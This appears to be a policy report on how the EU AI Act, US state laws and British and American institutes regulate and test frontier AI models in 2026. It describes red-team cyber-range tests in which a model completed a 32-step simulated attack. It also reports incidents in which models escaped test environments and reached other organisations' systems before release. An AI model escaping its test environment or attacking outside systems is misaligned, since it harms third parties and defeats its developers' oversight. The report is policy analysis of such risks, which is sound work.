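The states have also offered Washington a way to reduce the burden without pre-emption. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, provided the rule also required audits. Congress could create something close to a single national system by passing a law as strict as the states' own. It has not done so, which suggests that much of the dispute is about how strict the rules should be, not just how many sets there are.

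A better argument for pre-emption is the democratic one that a framework a company writes for California will shape the model people use in Texas, though Texans have no vote in California. National security is also a federal responsibility, and state emergency offices are an unlikely place to manage it. These are good reasons for Congress to take over AI safety regulation, but poor reasons to abolish the state laws before it does.

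### The country or its government?

One argument for counting state laws is that developers cannot easily avoid them. Many of the developers that SB 53 covers have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Moving away would not help them much, because New York's act also covers any frontier model deployed or operating in the state, wherever its developer is based. California, New York and Illinois have only about a fifth of the American population, but a developer would have to give up some of its richest markets to avoid all three. People everywhere can also read the frameworks that developers publish.

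Ignoring state law would penalise the United States for being a federation, since its constitution leaves much regulation to the states. The states are the main regulators of insurance, for example, and American insurers are still considered regulated.

The objection to counting state laws is that leadership implies a deliberate choice, and the federal government has not chosen these rules. It would be strange to credit Trump's administration with the kind of laws it has told its lawyers to challenge. State politicians present their laws as a substitute for federal action. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), and McNerney said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The Constitution also bars states from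 making treaties. When American officials negotiate at the G20 or with China, they speak for an administration that opposes much of what the states have done.

SB 53 is fairly durable by American standards. Ending it would take an act of Congress, a court ruling or repeal by California, whereas Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months and ended with one signature. State laws are still sometimes dismissed as fragile because Congress could override all three at once.

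A sensible rule is to count every binding duty on developers in a jurisdiction, whether state or federal, but to credit leadership to the government that imposed it. By that rule, the United States has had binding frontier rules since January 2026, seven months before the EU could enforce its own. California, not the federal government, can claim to be a pioneer and even a leader, since Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law, so counting the states does not put the United States ahead on scope.

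State laws also add little to regulatory capacity in Bach and Newman's sense. They add sanctions for breaking safety duties, but they make the system less coherent. From January, a serious incident could require reports to offices in three states, none of which has a right to test the model involved. The federal institute tests models but cannot fine anyone. A single regulator with both powers would be stronger than the two levels of government are separately, especially while the federal government is trying to overrule the states.

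It is still hard to judge how well the states use their powers. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

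## What does European law demand of frontier developers, and is it enforced?

The EU can fine a frontier developer far more than any American state can. It can also demand to examine the model itself, which California, New York and Illinois cannot do. By early December 2026 it had not announced any fines or examinations. Its enforcement powers had taken effect only four months earlier, a year after the safety duties began to apply to developers.

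### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is too loose to settle borderline cases, so the Commission has added a numerical test. According to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. By the usual approximation, training a model with seven billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about that many operations, and such a model is small by current standards.

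Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller version of a covered model is also covered, so a developer cannot leave the category by compressing its model. Companies that adapt someone else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, roughly when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

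Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate other models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors it should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of businesses that use it in the EU.

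| Category | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than $10^{23}$ operations, and able to generate language | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Systemic-risk model | More than $10^{25}$ operations, or a Commission decision | The same, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

*Art. 52 AI Act*, the procedural provision as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the systemic-risk condition or they learn that it will. Since developers plan training runs in advance, the Commission should often receive the notice before the model exists. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but it must show this from the model's capabilities.

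The Commission can also change the $10^{25}$ threshold itself, through secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to pass. California's legislature would have to vote to change the equivalent number in SB 53. The Commission could use this flexibility to tighten or loosen the rules. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. A fixed threshold would cover more companies each year, and the Commission will have to decide whether it wants that.

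### What a developer must do

Developers of all general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

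Developers that release a model's weights openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two, unless the model is a systemic-risk one.

These duties have more to do with copyright and fair dealing between companies than with catastrophes. The safety duties are in Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the text, their developers must:

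- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU that may come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyber attacks

The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the American state laws. Large developers in California must by law follow their own frameworks, but in the EU a developer could follow its framework and still break the law because the framework left a serious risk in place.

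Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify how much risk is too much or what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity, so a company that read only the Act would struggle to know whether it had complied. The Code of Practice is supposed to clarify both.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Code has three chapters. Two of them, on transparency and copyright, deal with Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, deals with Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted this safety chapter, which asks a developer to do roughly the following:

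1. Write a safety framework. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and then give the AI Office a copy.
2. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
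3. Analyse each risk. This means testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer compares its estimate with risk tiers that it set beforehand, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it holds the model back or withdraws it until it has reduced the risk.
5. Put safeguards in place. Some limit what the model will do for users, and others protect its weights from thieves, including the developer's own staff.
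6. Send the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report sets out the test results and explains why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Keep watching after release, update the report when the risks change, and report serious incidents.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Most of the steps resemble the Seoul commitments of 2024. Developers still set their own tiers in step four, so the Code has not solved the main weakness of those commitments. But they must now defend their choice to a regulator who sees the evidence and can disagree, a role nobody had under the Seoul commitments.

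The requirement for outside evaluation is also firmer than in the Seoul text. Developers should bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could use the second exception as an excuse to skip outside evaluation.

The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter for all but the first. But the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches appears to cover a model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, which could fall outside all three state laws.

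The public learns less from the European system than from the Californian one. Developers send their model reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. Developers are probably more candid with officials as a result, but outside researchers largely have to trust that the regulator is diligent.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

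The European Commission lists 21 signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are small European firms with no frontier model.

| Position | Developers | Proof of meeting the safety duties | Proof of meeting the transparency and copyright duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list of signatories | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and 15 others | The Code | The Code |
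| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | The Code | Other means |
| Did not sign | Meta, and all the leading Chinese developers | Other means | Other means |

Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, and so had three Chinese companies. Companies were evidently more willing to make a promise when no regulator could enforce it. Meta could still sign the Code, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

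Signing the Code changes only how a developer proves that it has met its duties. Meta, which did not sign, has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Officials will presumably judge those means against the Code, because they have no other standard, so Meta may do much the same work with more paperwork. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

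The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act. The Act reserves a stronger protection, a legal presumption of compliance, for developers that follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

### Questions, access, withdrawal and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

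The European Commission can demand information from developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or other means, including source code. In 2026 the Commission adopted an implementing regulation that sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines.

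Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine. Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which makes foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU. Oddly, the provision does not mention Article 55. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking Article 55, but it can request specific safety measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can request a missing document without such an evaluation.

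For fines, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year ($T$) and €15 million:

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03 \times T,\ \text{€15 million})$$

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, and it weighs more heavily the smaller the company is. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it equals 15% of a year's sales. Fast-growing companies get an unintended discount because the 3% is based on the previous year. If a developer's sales have doubled since then, the 3% amounts to 1.5% of its current turnover.

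To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It does not have to prove that a model was unsafe, because withholding information or refusing access to a model is itself an offence. This matters because the Commission knows less than the companies it supervises. Before it decides, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

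Withdrawal from the EU market probably worries a large developer more than a fine. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose more from two months off the market (about 3.3% of annual revenue) than from the maximum fine. In Bach and Newman's terms, the loss $L$ is high. Developers' estimate of $p$, the chance that the Commission catches and punishes them, depends on how it uses its powers.

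### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses but not its rules on frontier models. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, opposed a delay and said that technical standards had to be ready on time (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The standards were late, and two months later the Commission proposed a postponement in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, explaining that consultations had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. The amendments became law in July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

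| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance of models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

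Public bodies and certain companies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. The start date for this related duty has also moved and is now 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Omnibus gave more time to organisations that sell or use AI for hiring, lending and medicine, but not to the companies that build systemic-risk models. Lobbying may partly explain this, since the first group has far more companies and many are European. There was also a practical reason to treat the groups differently, because frontier developers already had the Code to work from while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards.

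SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) confirms that enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Frontier developers replace their best models every few months, so the Commission can act on most of what they sell today without waiting for the 2027 date.

### Four months of enforcement

By early December the Commission had not fined a developer, ordered a restriction or opened a formal proceeding under these rules. Publicly, it had only asked questions. In August it wrote to developers of the most advanced models about safety, and to more than 30 companies about their training data. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg expected the first formal proceedings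 in December or January.

The letters about training data offer a little evidence of how companies treat a duty that nobody enforces. Mondaq reports that the recipients had neither published the detailed summaries the Act requires nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some may sell only older models and so have until 2027 to comply, but the others had apparently ignored the law for a year. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places the companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so they were not all foreign firms overlooking a European rule.

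Whether the Commission's enforcement record is poor depends on the comparison. The American Commerce Department took two frontier models offline within three days of their release, using a statute that never mentions AI. The Commission looks slow by that standard, but it must give reasons, hear the developer and expect a court to review its decisions, and Commerce did very little of that. A closer comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine, against X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for a frontier developer would come in late 2028.

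That would be a long time in this industry. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent European leaders an open letter about it. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Objections to the European system

One complaint is that the technical standards are late. The Code was meant to apply only until a harmonised standard replaced it, which has not yet happened for frontier models. Developers therefore lack the legal certainty the Act was meant to give them. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry-led safety standards. They have most of the expertise, so they will have to play some role, but it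 would be unwise to let them write the document that creates a presumption in their own favour. A late standard does less damage here than it did for high-risk uses, because the Code is detailed enough to apply and easier to revise than a standard.

Limited staff is a more serious problem. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they supervise some of the richest companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has spoken of the office's "lack of capacities". The Commission has tried to compensate with outside expertise. It can call on the Scientific Panel, has hired specialist safety firms, and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency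 requirements* (2026) also describes channels through which whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches.

Tips from insiders could help more than extra officials, since a regulator can rarely guess what a developer has left out of its report. Even so, the open letter is right that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. The compute figure is especially important because it determines whether the most demanding duties apply.

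Technology companies object mainly to the burden. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports their argument that the law slows innovation and forces them to hire lawyers instead of engineers. He adds that Europeans may get some of the most advanced models a few weeks late, but thinks the wait might be worth it. The complaint about burden is weak for the safety duties, because they apply to few companies, most of which had agreed in Seoul to do similar work. The delay is a real drawback, though. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, European defenders would get it weeks after defenders elsewhere, while attackers in other countries would not have to wait.

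Europeans also disagree about which risks deserve attention. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She does not want the Commission to devote all its resources to cyber attacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Under the Omnibus, the duties for AI used in hiring or credit will not apply until December 2027. That weakens the usual reply to her concern, which is that national authorities can deal with discrimination in those areas, whereas only the AI Office can supervise frontier models.

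American pressure may matter more than any of these. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission applied its digital markets rules. Nearly every company the Commission might fine under Article 55 is American. If fear of retaliation makes officials settle for promises, developers will notice, and $p$ will fall though the law has not changed.

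### Does the law cover a model before its release?

The hardest legal dispute is about models that a developer has not put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers read this as putting testing out of the AI Office's reach.

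The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model had left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that an escape could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

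Article 55 gives that second argument some support, because it requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The lawyers can answer that Article 55 covers only general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that an unreleased prototype is not one. On that view, a developer must look back at the risks of development once it releases a model, but the law doesn't cover a model that is never released.

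The official's argument seems the weaker of the two. The exemption depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and a model that breaks out of a test has not clearly been placed on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer had already released the model and was testing it again, since the exemption covers only the period before release.

Internal use raises a similar problem. Under the guidelines that the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, a model can count as on the market without a public release if the developer uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. This rule would give a bank's customers some protection if a developer ran the bank's service on an unreleased model. It is much less clear that the rule covers a company that uses its best model only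 for AI research, where recursive self-improvement would be most likely to start. California's SB 53 does cover that case, at least on paper.

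## Which government can examine a frontier model before release?

None of the three has a clear legal right to examine a frontier model before release. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but lawyers disagree about whether it can do this before the developer puts the model on the market. Britain and the United States often see models before release because developers let them. AISI probably has the best public record of testing before release, though events in September 2026 showed how easily its access could stop.

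### Three testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to make developers hand over a model. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department and relies on agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, restated the policy of regulating sector by sector.

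Access has improved since 2024, when MPs found that some developers were withholding access to their models. Narayan has told Parliament that AISI has tested more than 30 models. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. When an MP asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan said the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

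CAISI, now officially called CAISSI, also depends on agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original agreements as non-binding. In June 2026, Donald Trump's order gave the NSA the role of deciding which models fall under the voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early access. A developer can refuse both American and British requests, but since the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, refusing an American request carries a risk that refusing a British one does not. MLex reports an apparent lack of coordination between American civilian and intelligence agencies, so bringing in the NSA's expertise may have made the American system less coherent.

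The AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model, but it has yet to announce an evaluation. Developers must notify the Commission of their systemic-risk models, so the Office would know when to request one.

| | AISI | CAISI and the NSA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access | None | None under the 2026 order | Yes, but lawyers dispute whether it covers unreleased models |
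| Access before release in practice | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with an interruption in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements, and up to 30 days under the 2026 order | Developers' written reports by the time of release |
| Budget | About £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year for CAISI, according to the press; secret for the NSA | Part of the Commission's budget |
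| Technical staff | About 100 employees in all | Probably a few dozen at CAISI; secret at the NSA | 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety |
| Published evaluations | Regular, with results for named models | Some from CAISI; the NSA's benchmark is classified | None announced |

AISI also publishes the most. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In June 2026 it made parts of its testing software public, so other researchers can build on its methods. CAISI has published less. A published evaluation also does not always show that the developer cooperated. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but anyone can download the models' weights.

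### Do the budget figures hold up?

Press reports usually put AISI's annual funding at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. Mint's *AI oversight* uses both figures to argue that Britain has already built the watchdog that American executives say they want.

The press figure of £66 million a year for Britain is roughly right. The UK government allocated £240 million to AISI in the Spending Review of June 2025. The money came out of a £2 billion settlement for AI (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), which covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30 (Wired-Gov, *Spending Review 2025*, 2025). Spread evenly, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year, about a tenth less than the press figure. The split may be uneven, so £66 million could still be correct for a particular year.

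AISI's current budget figure will soon be out of date. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but did not say over how long. If AISI spent it over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £100 million.

The American figure of $10 million has weaker support, because press reports repeat it without citing a line in the federal budget. It is plausible for a small office, since it would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. But it excludes the NSA, which has a large secret budget and some of the government's best hackers. The comparison therefore shows that Britain spends far more on its civilian institute, but not that it spends more than the United States on testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities.

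AISI also has a smaller staff than one would expect from its budget. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is two and a half times the AI Office's safety staff of 40, but the comparison slightly overstates AISI's advantage because the AI Office's figure excludes colleagues who work on other parts of the law.

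### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 are a good example of what the institute can do. One test used a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of its ten attempts.

Three out of ten may sound modest, but a long attack punishes small mistakes. Suppose for simplicity that every step is equally hard and that success at one does not affect the next. If $p$ is the chance of getting through a single step, the chance of finishing is $p^{32}$, so

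$$p^{32} = 0.3 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963$$

A model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten. At 90%, it would finish only about 3% of attempts. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes go back and try again, but it explains why scores on such a test can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

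They rose the following month. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a gap this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

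The results also depend on how much the tester spends. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and the tester pays for the computing power to process them. AISI capped one set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. In other experiments it allowed up to 100 million. In July it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded institute might therefore report that a model is safer than it is, and both the institute and the public might miss the error.

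AISI's findings could not have changed much about the release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already decided against general release and was offering the model only to selected partners. The tests provided independent evidence for that decision when some people were dismissing the company's warnings as marketing. They also gave the British government and other possible targets a reason to fix their own systems quickly. But if Anthropic had chosen to sell the model to everyone, AISI could only have objected, in private or in public.

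AISI has influenced the details of other models. The Star reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Developers try to fix the faults and report back, and an AISI scientist told the paper that they "actually strengthen their system with us". Narayan says the findings have led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. Both accounts come from the British side, but they are plausible because a developer has good reason to repair a fault that someone else found for free.

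Testing is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. AISI made a related point in a letter that Andy Burnham read to MPs in November (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Even a government with full access before release would sometimes have to decide without knowing whether a model was safe.

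### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week.

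Anthropic gave no public reason and, according to Bloomberg, none to AISI either. The most informative account is the Financial Times report that broke the story, summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. At first only vetted American organisations received the model. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked the company to leave AISI out, but they had no confirmation.

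Later that month it emerged that Trump's administration had made such a request, telling OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which officials asked the companies not to share models with AISI before release. AISI might still have tested a model after the Americans had finished under Bloomberg's version, but would have had to wait for the launch under the Telegraph's. Neither report mentions a legal order, so compliance was apparently voluntary. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month.

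LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request caused the refusal over Mythos 5.1. The timing leaves room for doubt, because the press reported the request about three weeks after the launch and nobody has published when officials made it. OpenAI also gave AISI its Astra model at about the same time as Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back. If the request already applied to both companies, OpenAI must have ignored it or obtained an exception. But Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to be careful, because it had recently lost two models to export controls and had promised the government closer cooperation. Some American influence seems likely, but a direct instruction about Mythos 5.1 remains unproven.

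On the day the story spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cyber incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That promise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic simply disliked outside scrutiny.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied Washington for the change. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies had commented when Reuters reported the news. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

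The interruption was short and AISI kept its funding and staff throughout, but it still mattered because models are changing fast. In May, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its previous estimate of eight months. At that rate, an institute that lost access for six months would be describing models with less than half the cyber ability of the newest ones.

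Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in April 2024 that it would test models jointly with its American counterpart and share access to them. Despite that agreement, the White House asked companies two years later to keep their models from AISI.

### Is it better to ask or to demand?

Some people think AISI is stronger without legal powers. A good tester needs more than the public version of a model. It helps to see the developer's own test results and to know how the safeguards work, but competitors and hackers would want this information too. A developer that expects a fine may share only what the law requires. Kyle made a version of this argument when he renamed the institute, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He described its staff as scientists and said their work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier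 companies.

Voluntary testing is also quick. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model, far faster than the AI Office has moved. AISI can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, without having to show that a statute covers it. The best evidence for voluntary testing is that companies have let AISI find faults in their products and have then fixed them.

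Critics such as Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, reply that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes his call for mandatory independent tests. It also gives the government's view that one withheld model may be a single decision rather than a policy. That was a fair point in early September, but it became much less persuasive once the American request was public.

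Voluntary access could also fail in the cases where a test would be most useful, because a developer that suspects a serious fault in its model has more reason to launch without a test than a confident developer does. AISI's one real sanction is publicity, and the government weakens it by refusing to say who has submitted models, so a company that declines may face no consequences unless a journalist finds out.

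Candour towards companies can also leave Parliament less well informed. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The delay may just have been poor administration. But if the public has to take the institute's private work on trust, MPs at least need to be able to question the people who do it.

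Legal powers would probably not destroy trust. Bank supervisors can impose heavy penalties and still talk frankly with banks every day, partly because the banks know they will need the supervisor's goodwill again. The Commons committee's plan would in any case leave fines to a separate regulator. Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. In November he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

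Dependence on Washington is the harder problem, and a British law would only partly solve it. A right of access would most naturally apply to models that companies offer in Britain, so it might not have covered Mythos 5.1 at first, when only American organisations had it. American officials could also turn a request into a legal ban. The export controls of June 2026 covered foreign nationals everywhere, which on a plain reading included AISI's British scientists. A company that faced both a British duty to share a model and an American ban on sharing it would almost certainly obey the Americans, who can prosecute its executives and shut down its main business.

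A government can also use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. After the Mythos 5.1 refusal, Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might see American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship", referring to its rules on online speech. He was not speaking for the White House, but an administration that shared his view could easily act on it by delaying Britain's access.

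A statutory right would still be worth having in the ordinary case, where a developer wants British customers and Washington has no objection. It would stop a company from skipping a test to meet a tight launch schedule, and a company that wanted to cooperate could cite its legal duty when under informal American pressure not to. The AI Office already has such a right over models on the European market, but an American ban could block its access too. If the Commission demanded a model that Washington had forbidden foreigners to see, it could fine the developer and exclude the model from Europe, but its experts would still not have examined it.

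## How did the three respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the incidents of 2026, AI models reached other organisations' systems while their developers were still training or testing them, so a test just before release would have come too late. Britain, the United States and the European Union faced the same events and mostly the same companies, so we can compare what each could find out and what it did.

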